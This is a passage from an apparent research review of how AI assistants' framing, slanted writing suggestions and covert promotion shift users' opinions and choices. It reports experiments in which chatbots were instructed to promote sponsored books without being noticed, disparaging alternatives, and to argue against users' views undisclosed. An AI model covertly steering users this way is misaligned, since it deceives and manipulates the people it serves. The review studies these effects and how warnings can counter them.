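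People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical one were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Participants with either assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The standardised effects on this answer were 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, less than half the effect on the writing.

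The suggestions may have influenced people by giving them arguments they had not thought of. Jakesch and colleagues doubted that this was the whole explanation, because the slant appeared in people's first sentences and did not grow as they wrote. This pattern is weak evidence, since a sentence accepted from a slanted assistant will be slanted whether or not it persuaded the writer.

Several of the same researchers tested the explanation more directly in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, a 2026 paper in Science Advances by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues. It reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026) describes both in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone, another received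 pro-testing suggestions from GPT-3.5, and a third read a list of the model's arguments before writing but received no suggestions. On a five-point scale, the people who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than those who wrote alone. The suggestions also had more effect than the list.

The people who read the list had the same arguments, so new arguments cannot explain the whole effect. But the comparison does not isolate framing, because attention and repetition could also explain the difference. The suggestions kept appearing while people wrote, whereas a reader could skim the list once and forget it.

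About 30% of people who saw suggestions accepted none of them. Dolan writes that their opinions shifted too, which would mean that seeing a suggestion is enough to change someone's opinion. Williams-Ceci herself is more cautious, saying that attitudes shifted "even including" these people. The average across everyone could shift even if these people's opinions did not.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. According to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, the suggestions leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right on felon voting rights and fracking. The control group's opinions did not move, but the other participants' opinions moved towards the model's side, so the effect is not limited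 to one political direction.

Williams-Ceci offers three possible mechanisms. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, they may infer their opinions from their own text, or the suggested arguments may come to mind more easily. The experiments could not distinguish between these mechanisms, only the last of which is salience. A further experiment could show people the suggestions and then have them write about something else. If salience is responsible, their opinions should still shift.

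### Sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick one book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495. One group used a search engine. The others used a chat assistant that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Software randomly marked a fifth of the books on offer as sponsored, and most participants were not told.

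Books were marked as sponsored at random, so sponsorship had nothing to do with how good a book was. People who merely learned more about the books would still have chosen a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

| Condition | How the system treated sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book (95% interval) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Listed them first | 22.4% (18.3–26.5) | 2.9% |
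| Chat placement | Showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% (22.5–31.2) | 3.6% |
| Active promotion | The model had instructions to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% (56.4–65.9) | 17.9% |
| Promotion with labels | As above, with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% (50.6–60.4) | 35.1% |
| Concealed promotion | The model had instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% (35.9–45.5) | 9.5% |

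Moving from search to chat did not significantly change how often users chose the sponsored books when the descriptions stayed neutral. Telling the model to promote those books more than doubled the rate. Even concealed promotion raised it by about 14 percentage points over chat with neutral descriptions. The five models did not differ significantly in any condition.

The transcripts show that under active promotion, the models wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and almost always praised the sponsored book in superlatives or emotional language. They rarely made outright false claims, but they often added warnings about the other books or described them flatly.

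The models praised sponsored books so often that the effect of the praise was hard to measure. The best predictors of a sponsored choice were warnings about other books and flat descriptions of them. These are correlations, because the models decided which techniques to use in each conversation. Still, they suggest that much of the influence came from emphasis. An answer about whether to take a job offer could steer the user in the same way, with three lively sentences about the offer and half of a dull sentence about staying in the current job.

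Salvi and colleagues also tested whether people valued the book they had chosen by offering them a dollar instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions. The researchers take this as a sign that the promotion produced real conviction, but that conclusion is too strong, because most people in every condition preferred a dollar even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. The test also could not measure whether they would have liked another book better.

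The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer, which resembles the disclosure test for manipulation. The share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 points in the three promotion conditions, by 3.2 points in chat placement and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in search. If 35% had kept their book at first, a 5-point fall means that one in seven of them changed their minds. The proportion was probably higher among people with sponsored books, since the others had less reason to change their minds. If all the reversals came from people with sponsored books, nearly one in four of them changed their minds under active promotion. By this test, most people stood by their choice to keep the book, but a substantial minority did not.

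### How many people noticed

The detection score in the table combines two questions. Participants first said whether they had noticed any bias or promotional steering. Those who had then named the books they thought the system had favoured. A person's score is the share of the named books that really were sponsored, and anyone who noticed nothing scores zero. The average score is therefore:

detection score = share who noticed bias × average accuracy of those who did

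Under active promotion, 22.3% of people noticed bias, and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives a score of 17.9%. Under concealed promotion, only 14.6% noticed bias, and 68.0% of the books they named were sponsored. The scores are low mainly because few people suspected anything. Those who did could usually identify the promoted books.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how many people report bias even without active promotion. It implies that 10–12% did so in the search and chat-placement conditions, where the descriptions were neutral, and the books they named were sponsored only 24.4% and 37.6% of the time, respectively. Some of the 22.3% might therefore have reported bias anyway.

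Someone can score zero without having been fooled. Even with labels on the screen, the score was only 35.1%. Some people may have seen the word "Sponsored", thought of it as ordinary advertising, and answered that they had noticed no bias. The score also doesn't count the sponsored books a person missed, so someone who named one and overlooked three would score 100%.

People notice a slant less often when they agree with it. In the 2023 co-writing study, only 10% of participants whose opinion the assistant supported recognised that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose opinion it opposed. Most participants in the 2026 experiments also called the biased suggestions reasonable and balanced. A user who already wants the new job is therefore probably the least likely to notice that an answer favours it.

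People may even think better of a system when it misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative than people who heard the case against it, and reported more trust in AI.

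This is a problem for a small study that infers awareness from such ratings. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate from 1 to 9 how immoral various acts were, and then discuss them. One chatbot tried to change their ratings, and another kept to neutral subjects.

| What the chatbot argued for | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
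|---|---|---|---|
| More leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Stricter standards (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

Ratings in the neutral conversations did not change significantly. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude that the participants were unaware of the influence. But someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for something and still like it. Also, with 53 people, finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the two chatbots' ratings were equal.

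It is also uncertain whether the chatbot caused the shifts. It argued for leniency when a rating was high and for strictness when it was low, so it always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to move that way when people rate something a second time, even without any persuasion. The acts in the neutral conversations started with an average rating near the middle, so those conversations are a poor check for this effect. The researchers report that further analyses ruled out this explanation.

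### Eight weeks of unannounced argument

Most of these studies measured people's opinions soon after a task the researchers had set. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without telling them it was trying to persuade them. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

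Eight weeks of hidden argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the hidden argument shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users to talk about politics.

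A study of this size cannot measure so small an effect precisely. If each group had about 1,050 people, and their opinions before and after correlated at 0.7, the margin of error would be about 0.06 either way. The true effect could then be zero or nearly 0.1, but not close to 0.36.

The average also depends on how often people mentioned the policy. If the topic came up for only one user in ten, and the chatbot moved each of those users by 0.34, the average over everyone would be 0.034. The result would then mean that hidden arguments are rare rather than weak. This distinction may matter little for an election, because the rarity comes from how people use chatbots. It matters more for the job offer, where the user has raised the topic and every answer about it has a frame.

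The open conversation probably also benefited from coming at the end, since an argument from the first week had almost two months to fade.

The chatbot in this experiment argued against what people already thought, which is different from framing. An argument offers reasons, so a single argument probably has more effect than a single choice of emphasis. But it also gives people something to resist, and it can appear only when its topic comes up. A framing, such as the assumption that a career should keep advancing, could affect answers about job offers, evening courses and where to live. An experiment on framing would have to vary an assumption like this across all of the chatbot's answers for eight weeks, then measure how much weight people gave to their careers.

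Kalla's result supports a doubt that others had already raised. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that AI systems can persuade people but argues that meaningful real-world influence may be harder to achieve. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that political campaigns and intelligence agencies already have access to highly persuasive models, and finds no evidence that AI persuasion has worked outside studies. This is a reasonable argument about campaigns, because their opponents look for them, but a default frame could influence people without any campaign to find.

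### Whether small effects add up

Teng and colleagues give the usual reply that even tiny effects become large when billions of people use these systems. This could mean either that a small effect reaches many people or that the effect grows within each person.

If an assistant moved 1% of ten million users from one side of a question to the other, 100,000 people would change sides, but the net shift in opinion would be that large only if they all moved in the same direction. In Kalla's experiment, the chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so movements by supporters and opponents of the policy would partly cancel out in the population. A default frame that favoured the same side for everyone would not have this cancelling effect.

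Within one person, the total depends on how fast each effect fades. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) quotes the psychologist David Rand on earlier experiments with persuasive chatbots, in which about half of the effect remained after a month in Britain and about a third in the United States. Suppose that a user meets the same slant every week, and that a share *r* of each effect remains after four weeks. The effect of the most recent eight weeks is *S*. Everything older contributes the same total as the whole series, reduced by *r*² because it is at least eight weeks old. The eventual total *T* is therefore:

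*T* = *S* + *r*²*T*, which gives *T* = *S* / (1 − *r*²)

If half of the effect remains after each month, *S* = 0.034 gives a *T* of about 0.045. If a third remains, *T* is about 0.038. Under either assumption, eight weeks would produce most of the effect that a lifetime of the same treatment could. If none of the effect faded, a year would produce about 0.22.

Effects do not fade quite as steadily as the formula assumes. In the comparison of AI systems with expert debaters, about 15% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months, while halving every month would have left 3% at most. If a small part of every effect is permanent, the total keeps growing slowly. Teng and colleagues found no fading over two weeks, but only 47 people returned for the follow-up. They describe the effect as growing stronger, although the ratings just after the conversation and two weeks later did not differ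 significantly.

The evidence therefore does not support a confident claim that small effects add up to large ones within each person, at least for political arguments. Nobody knows how fast the effect of a frame fades, and it may have little time to fade if users see the frame every day.

### Why some warnings worked and others did not

Telling people about a slant they may not notice does not always reduce its influence. In the second Science Advances experiment, some participants were warned before writing that the assistant was biased, and others were warned immediately afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in their opinions. "Sponsored" labels made no significant difference to which books people chose. In two other experiments, however, warnings clearly reduced a chatbot's influence.

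In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without disclosure, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100. It rose by only 6.3 points in a group that first saw a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would take, the method it would use and the order to hide its aim. The card also identified the system as an AI, but a label that did only this had no meaningful effect.

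*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans who each held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that trade deficits reduce a country's wealth. ChatGPT tried to correct each person's view. Some participants had first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, next to a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. This warning reduced the change in their beliefs by 28% (95% interval 16–40%). With the warning, 22.1% completely reversed their view, compared with 34.4% without it.

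Along with the test of disclosure in conversations about conspiracy theories, this makes five results to compare:

| Task | What people learned | When | Change in the system's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an essay | The assistant is biased | Before or after | No reduction found |
| Choosing a book | The chatbot will promote some books, which have labels | Before and during | 61.2% to 55.5%, not significant |
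| Discussing a conspiracy theory | The model will try to change your mind | Before | 10.9 to 9.1 points, not detectable |
| Discussing a policy | The chatbot's position, method and order to hide its aim | Before, with a reminder during | 12.6 to 6.3 points |
| Discussing an economic belief | The model favours the party you oppose | Before | 28% less |

Part of the disagreement may come from the size of the studies. The "Sponsored" labels changed the rate of sponsored choices by roughly −12.5 to +1 points (95% interval). Active promotion had raised that rate by 34.4 points over chat placement. If the labels had reduced this effect by 28%, as the political warning did, the rate would have fallen by 9.6 points, which is well within the interval, so the labels could have worked as well as the warning. They almost certainly did not halve the effect, which would have required a fall of 17 points.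 Salvi and colleagues also ran the condition without labels in January and the one with labels in February, on different recruits, which weakens the comparison.

The conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues does not contradict the finding that disclosing intent can halve persuasion, because it was too small to reliably detect a halving (about 5.5 points). The writing experiment may also have been too small. If its 1,097 participants were split into four equal groups, it could reliably detect a difference between two groups of about 0.24 standard deviations, or 0.17 after adjusting for participants' earlier opinions. The biased suggestions in the 2023 study moved opinions by only about 0.2 standard deviations in total, so halving that effect would make a difference of about 0.1.

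Timing does not explain the pattern. Warnings before the task succeeded in two experiments and failed in others, and the "Sponsored" labels were visible throughout. Telling people afterwards can also work. In the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, later corrections reversed the conspiracy beliefs that a model had created. But people can learn from a correction which claims were wrong, while those told only that the assistant was biased have to work out what to discard.

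The type of warning is a better explanation. The two warnings that clearly worked told people which way the model would push. DiGiuseppe and Robison also tested a message saying that models have biases and that companies try to correct them, without naming a direction. People who read it changed their beliefs significantly more than people who read that the model favoured the other party.

Dolan reports that the warning in the writing experiment was about bias, while Scientific American reports that it was about misinformation. If people were looking for false statements, they might have found nothing wrong with a series of true but one-sided suggestions.

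Naming the direction cannot be the whole explanation, because the "Sponsored" labels identified exactly which books the chatbot was promoting, but not how it promoted them. A person could see that a book was sponsored without realising that the chatbot was disparaging the others. When people were again offered a dollar to give up their books, after learning how the experiment worked, those who had seen the labels accepted about as often as those who had not. This suggests that people who had seen the labels still learned something new from the full explanation.

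The task may also matter, because people can defend their own position in a conversation. Those who read the strongest political warning wrote more to ChatGPT and argued with it more, rather than simply dismissing it. People who saw the card with the chatbot's instructions also reported more counterarguing. Someone finishing an essay or choosing a book has no one to argue with and may keep using whatever the assistant provides. Williams-Ceci suggests that warnings may need to appear next to the biased suggestions as people write.

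A crossed experiment could separate these explanations. Participants would either discuss an issue with a model or write about it with the model's suggestions. Within each task, some would receive no warning, some a general warning about bias, some the direction of the bias, and some the model's full instructions. If the instructions worked in both tasks, the explanation would be the type of warning. If nothing worked in the writing task, the explanation would be the task.

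Reducing an assistant's influence does not necessarily improve people's judgment. In the political experiment, ChatGPT had instructions to be truthful and to defend the consensus among economists, so a warning that made it less persuasive left more people with beliefs that most economists reject. A useful warning would make people more sceptical of bad advice than of good advice, and an experiment can test this only if it includes both.

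### What users could try themselves

These warnings came from people who knew, or claimed to know, how the system worked. Users normally don't, so they need a method that works without that knowledge. They could ask for the opposite frame. After reading the growth answer, for example, a user could write, "Now answer as if keeping the life I have were the goal."

None of the experiments in this section assigned people to ask for the opposite framing. A test could give everyone an answer framed around growth, then have half of them ask for the opposite framing and the other half ask a neutral factual question, so that both groups spend the same time thinking. Participants would then say what they would choose and how much each consideration mattered. The UK AI Security Institute advises users to ask questions instead of stating beliefs, but the study behind that advice did not measure what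 people decided after reading the answers.

The book experiment suggests one way the method could fail. A model with hidden instructions to promote the move might describe the choice to stay as flatly and cautiously as the models described books without a sponsor. The user would then read both sides but see the best case only for moving. Asking a second assistant would avoid the first one's instructions, although both assistants might assume that a career has a natural next step.

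## Which findings about human framing carry over to AI systems

If findings about human framing apply to AI assistants, evaluators could use them to predict which answers will influence people and under what conditions. The findings might apply in three ways. People might respond to a frame from an assistant as they do to one from a newspaper. A model might choose differently when the wording of a problem changes. Or a model might react to a text as human readers do, so researchers could test answers on it instead of on people. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. For example, a model could give the same answer to both versions of the disease problem and still write answers that steer its users.

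### How large the effects are in people

Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political framing. On average, frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions and negligible effects on behaviour. A medium effect is conventionally about 0.5 standard deviations, and the 22-point gap in the pooled studies of the disease problem is equivalent to about 0.45.

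The effects of AI-written text look smaller, but most of the experiments compared each slanted text with a baseline. The disease problem compares two opposing frames. Three of the AI experiments also had opposing versions, so one can add the two shifts to get the distance between them:

| Experiment | Shift one way | Shift the other way | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's liberal and conservative histories | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
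| Benefit and harm summaries, effect on attitudes | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Writing assistants for and against social media | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.41 |

These distances are similar to the human figures, so there is no sign that a frame becomes much weaker or stronger when a model writes it. The comparison is rough because the AI texts also differed in the facts they gave, and none of the experiments included the same frame from a human source.

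It is less clear whether AI frames also have little effect on behaviour. In the search experiment, the benefit summaries changed attitudes more than intentions, which fits the human pattern. But in the book experiment, models that actively promoted sponsored books more than doubled the share of people who chose one. Those models did much more than frame the options, and a choice between unfamiliar books is easier to influence than a habit such as voting. Taking a job in another city is a large commitment, so an answer could make the move sound more attractive without changing what the user does.

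### Whether it matters who the frame comes from

Druckman's *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (2001) found that frames changed people's opinions only when they came from a source those people considered credible. Similarly, in the two survey experiments reported in *Who said what?*, a frame worked only when its source shared the reader's ideology. With a matching source, people at either end of the political spectrum would oppose a Ku Klux Klan rally when the frame emphasized public safety, or support it when the frame emphasized free speech.

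Researchers have tested part of this with AI sources, but with arguments instead of frames. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in support of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. All participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message.

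Support rose by 9.74 points on average. It rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that was not statistically significant (95% interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 more). The difference between the AI label and no label was close to zero. Nearly all participants believed the labels. Of the five participant characteristics the researchers examined, only age made a difference, with older people responding less well to the AI label than to the human one.

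The interval rules out that the AI label halved the messages' effect, but not that it reduced the effect by a quarter. When the researchers excluded people who had not believed their label, the estimated difference grew to 1.82 points and narrowly missed significance. The study, published in PNAS Nexus, therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Qazinform's headline, *AI warning labels do not work*. The labels also named an author but did not warn readers about anything in the message.

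Earlier findings are mixed on whether people discount what they know an AI wrote. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes a study in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI. In another study, people rated the source of some advice as less competent when they learned that an AI had written it, but they were just as willing to use the advice. The results may differ because some studies measure how persuasive a message seems, while others measure whether opinions change. Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a political message do not necessarily predict its effect on them.

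Both labels in the study described the author as an expert, so it does not test Druckman's condition. A better test would compare an assistant that readers trust with one they do not. The closest evidence is DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, in which telling people that ChatGPT favoured the opposing party reduced its influence by 28%. That reduction is much smaller than in *Who said what?*, where mismatched frames failed completely, but the experiment also concerns arguments.

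The effect of a frame may depend on its source more than the effect of an argument does. A reader can judge a statistic about student athletes without knowing who cited it, especially if the message names its evidence. But "the natural next step in your career" is informative only if the writer knows something about careers. A label that makes the writer seem ignorant should weaken the phrase's effect if people take the phrase as a hint, but should matter less if the phrase works by bringing promotion to mind.

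An experiment could test this by giving people the growth or stability answer, labelled as coming from either a careers adviser or an AI. Suppose the two answers move opinions 0.4 standard deviations apart with the human label. If the AI label halved this gap, the researchers would need about 780 people in each of the four groups, or about 3,100 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study by Gallegos and colleagues had about half that many participants, and its messages all argued for the policy.

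### Rival frames and fading effects

Political framing is weaker when people hear more than one side. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Chong and Druckman found that opposing frames of similar strength tend to offset each other, while a strong frame can influence people more than a weak one they hear more often. Amsalem and Zoizner likewise found only small effects in the more realistic experiments where frames competed.

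Frames also have limited effect on opinions that people already hold firmly. *Framing Effects* describes a survey experiment that Bechtel and colleagues ran during a heated Swiss referendum campaign on immigration. Frames made voters more attached to their own party's position, whichever side the frame favored. An assistant's framing might therefore change opinions less on a well-known political dispute than on an obscure policy.

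The search experiment by Xu and colleagues comes closest to testing an AI source's frame against competing ones, because its one-sided summaries appeared on pages that also listed results for the other side. The summaries still changed participants' attitudes, but some participants may not have read the opposing results. None of the AI experiments described so far showed people opposing frames from two assistants and measured whether the frames cancelled each other out.

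The effect of a single frame usually weakens over the following days and weeks. For AI sources, researchers have tracked the decay of arguments much more closely than that of frames. In the comparison with expert debaters, most of the AI's effect had disappeared after five to ten months. Frames could fade faster than arguments, because an argument may leave the user with a new fact to remember, while emphasis does not. The effect of a frame could also last longer if the user makes a decision while still influenced by it. Someone who signs a contract the day after reading the growth answer still faces the consequences a month later, even if promotion no longer seems so important.

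### What is different about an assistant

A voter who hears one party's frame will probably hear the other party's too, but someone who asks an assistant about a job offer may read only one answer, because no organisation campaigns for people to stay in their current jobs. In this respect the user is more like a participant in a laboratory experiment than a Swiss voter, so the larger effects from experiments without competing frames may be the better guide. However, the user can also talk to a partner and friends, and knows a great deal about the decision.

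Unlike a newspaper reader, the user can also reply. Asking "What would my partner lose?" brings the missing consideration into the conversation, but a user who replies within the answer's frame will strengthen it. Experiments with fixed texts and most experiments on news framing cannot measure the effects of these replies.

Unlike a human adviser, one assistant can also give the same frame to a very large number of people. Suppose 10,000 people seek advice about similar job offers, and a growth frame raises the chance of accepting by 5 percentage points while a stability frame lowers it by 5. If 100 careers advisers see 100 people each, and each adviser's habitual frame is independent and equally likely to be either, most of the effects cancel. The average shift would typically be about 5/√100 = 0.5 points in either direction. If all 10,000 people ask one assistant that always uses the growth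 frame, the shift is the full 5 points.

Real careers advisers share a profession and a culture, so their frames would not be independent, and the contrast with an AI assistant is smaller than it would be if they were. Assistants also vary their answers with the user's wording. This is a reason to measure both how consistent an assistant's frames are and how strongly each one affects a reader.

### Whether wording changes what models choose

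*Framing QA* used questions that named an answer to show that wording can also affect a model's own decisions. *Linguistic Framing in Large Language Models* (Flusberg and Holmes, 2024) adapted experiments on people to test models on several kinds of framing, including word choice, metaphor and grammar. Some of the human effects appeared in the models and others did not, so replicating one effect in a model is weak evidence that another will replicate.

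Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, tested two versions of a voting problem. Everyone alive must choose A or B. People who choose A always survive, and people who choose B die if too few others choose it. The first version says outright that anyone who chooses A will survive. The second says that if most people choose A, those who chose B will die, and that if most choose B, everyone will survive. The models answered separately, with no means of coordinating. This is how often each family of models chose B:

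| Model family | First version | Second version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 7% | 97% | 90 points |
| Llama | 11% | 100% | 89 points |
| Qwen | 6% | 78% | 72 points |
| Gemini | 0% | 67% | 67 points |
| GPT | 2% | 67% | 65 points |
| DeepSeek | 10% | 60% | 50 points |
| GLM | 16% | 62% | 47 points |
| Grok | 35% | 53% | 18 points |

Five of the eight differences are larger than the 50-point gap that Tversky and Kahneman found in people. However, each model answered each version only five times, and the researchers pooled the answers within each model family. Repeated answers from one model are likely to be similar, so 40 answers from eight models provide less evidence than 40 answers from unrelated sources. This barely weakens the evidence for the Claude result, but it makes the ranking of the families less reliable.

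The second version also omits a fact stated in the first, that people who choose A are safe, although a careful reader can infer it. The disease problem has the same flaw. Wang and Zhang could add the missing sentence to the second version and see how much of the difference remained. They also did not give the problem to people, so the experiment cannot show whether the models' sensitivity is human-like.

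Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, studied how wording affects a model's social biases. They define *framing disparity* as the model's bias under positive wording minus its bias under negative wording:

framing disparity = bias(positive) − bias(negative)

One of their tests describes a scene with two people from different social groups and asks a question that the description does not answer, so the correct reply is "unknown". A positive bias score means the model's wrong answers tend to follow a stereotype, and a negative score means they tend to go against it. On questions about disability, a small Llama 3.2 model scored −13.3 under positive wording and 28.1 under negative wording. The disparity is −41.4, but the average is only 7.4, so someone who looked only at the average would miss most of the problem.

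Across eight open models, bias on this test was about twice as large under negative wording as under positive wording. On another test, which used requests involving stereotypes, all eight gave harmful replies more often when the requests were worded positively, perhaps because openly insulting requests are easier to recognise and refuse. Negative wording therefore does not always make a model more biased.

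The wordings are only loosely equivalent. Lim and colleagues pair "men are more rational than women" with "women are more emotional than men", but a person could be both rational and emotional, so some of the disparity may reflect a difference in meaning. Even so, a model audit that used only one wording would give a misleading result.

Lim and colleagues also tried a remedy in which the model considers the question in the opposite wording, writes guidelines for a fair answer and then revises its first answer. This reduced the framing disparity on the questions about stereotypes by 92% on average, while other prompting methods for reducing bias sometimes increased it. The remedy resembles a user asking for the opposite frame, except that the system does it before the user reads anything. A question about a job offer would be harder, because it has no correct answer like "unknown" that a model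 can give under either wording.

None of these results measures how much a model steers people. Grok's choices changed least in the voting problem, but that does not mean its advice has the least effect on readers. A model's sensitivity to wording can affect users indirectly. If a user describes staying as "losing" a 15% raise, a sensitive model may recommend the move, even though it would have recommended staying if the user had described the choice neutrally.

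### Why a matching output does not show a matching mechanism

A model and a person may respond to wording in the same way for different reasons, and *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* gives grounds for thinking so. The paper tested models on choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Like people, the models were more patient when the amounts were larger. They also showed the sign effect, a difference between how people treat delayed gains and delayed losses, and the hidden-zero effect, in which people become more patient when the choice states that taking money now means getting nothing later.

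But the models discounted delayed rewards differently from people. People's choices usually fit a hyperbolic formula, in which a reward *A* after a delay *t* is worth *A*/(1 + *kt*). The models' choices fit an exponential formula, *A* × *d*^*t*, where *d* is the share of its value that a reward keeps after each month of delay.

Suppose the choice is between $100 now and $120 in a month, and that *k* is 0.3. The $120 is worth 120/1.3, or about $92, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are delayed by a year, the $100 is worth 100/4.6, or about $22, and the $120 is worth 120/4.9, or about $24, so the person prefers to wait. An exponential chooser who also values the $120 at $92 in the first choice would never switch, because the extra year reduces both values by the same proportion. Both take the $100 in the first choice, so an experiment that used only that choice would miss the difference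 that appears when the delay changes.

The paper offers an explanation based on language. A model represents words and phrases as lists of numbers, and those with related meanings tend to have similar lists. The lists for large amounts of money were closer to those for words about delay and the future than the lists for small amounts were. A larger sum may therefore make the model more likely to choose the later option, by association. Psychologists have explained the same effect in people by self-control or by activity in the brain's reward system, but the paper suggests that associations in language may contribute too.

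So far, the associations have only been shown to correlate with the choices. To show that they cause the choices, researchers would have to change the model's representation of an amount, keep the rest of the problem the same, and see whether the choice changed.

Models may also imitate effects described in their training data, which contain many accounts of the disease problem and its famous result. The paper argues against this explanation for delayed rewards because the models did not reproduce the decimal effect, another known influence on people's choices. That argument is weaker than it looks, because few people have described the decimal effect, and a model that had learned from published descriptions would be most likely to miss such effects. The models' exponential discounting is better evidence against imitation, since textbooks often say that people discount hyperbolically.

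The mechanism behind a framing effect matters for predicting new cases and choosing a remedy. Telling people that a coin toss decided the wording should remove any framing effect that comes from inferring what the speaker thinks. Telling a model the same thing might not change its choice if that choice depends on associations between words, even if the model had matched people on every earlier test.

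### Whether models can stand in for human readers

Testing an answer on a thousand people is slow and expensive, so it would be useful if models could stand in for them. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, compared models with people on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and award a mark to any reply that changes their view. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned the mark. Eight models played the original poster and judged each reply separately.

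The models were wrong in 41.1% to 46.1% of their judgments. Half of the replies had succeeded, and random guessing would have been wrong 50% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5.

The models' errors also ran in different directions. From the error rates, one can calculate how often each model said that a reply had changed its view. The true figure is 50% by design:

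| Model and role | Missed a successful reply | Accepted an unsuccessful reply | Said the view changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, as the author | 30.9% | 13.4% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as the author | 8.0% | 37.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as an observer | 38.2% | 8.6% | 20.4% |

In the last row, the model predicted the author's reaction instead of playing the author. That change of instructions cut its estimate from about 80% to about 20%. A developer who used this model to test whether an answer steers people could get very different results depending on how the instructions described the reader.

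Averaging several models would not solve this, because they agreed with one another considerably more than with people. Models and people also responded differently to features of the text. Replies that introduced new material were more likely to persuade people and less likely to persuade models. Confident wording made replies more persuasive to people but had no detectable effect on models. Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded 41.7% of people and 24.3% of models, although there were only about 60 such replies.

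Because of these differences, a simulated reader might underestimate the effect of an answer that raises a consideration the user had not thought of, or that calls the move "clearly" the right choice. It might also overestimate the effect of appeals to credibility, which the models weighted too heavily.

The comparison sets a difficult standard for the models because each label records how one person reacted. The researchers did not ask other people to predict those reactions, and someone who had read only the post might also do little better than chance. A test for steering needs the average reaction of many readers, which may be easier to predict than a single person's. The forum's users had also asked to be challenged, unlike most people who consult an assistant, and the replies were arguments rather than variations in emphasis.

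Simulated readers could still help researchers choose which wordings to test on people. Before relying on them further, a researcher could take 50 pairs of answers that differ only in their frame, measure each pair's average effect on people, and check whether the models rank the pairs in the same order. Success with arguments on Reddit would not be enough to justify relying on the models here, and models that succeed with answers about jobs might still fail with answers about health.

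### Whether consulting a model makes people less biased

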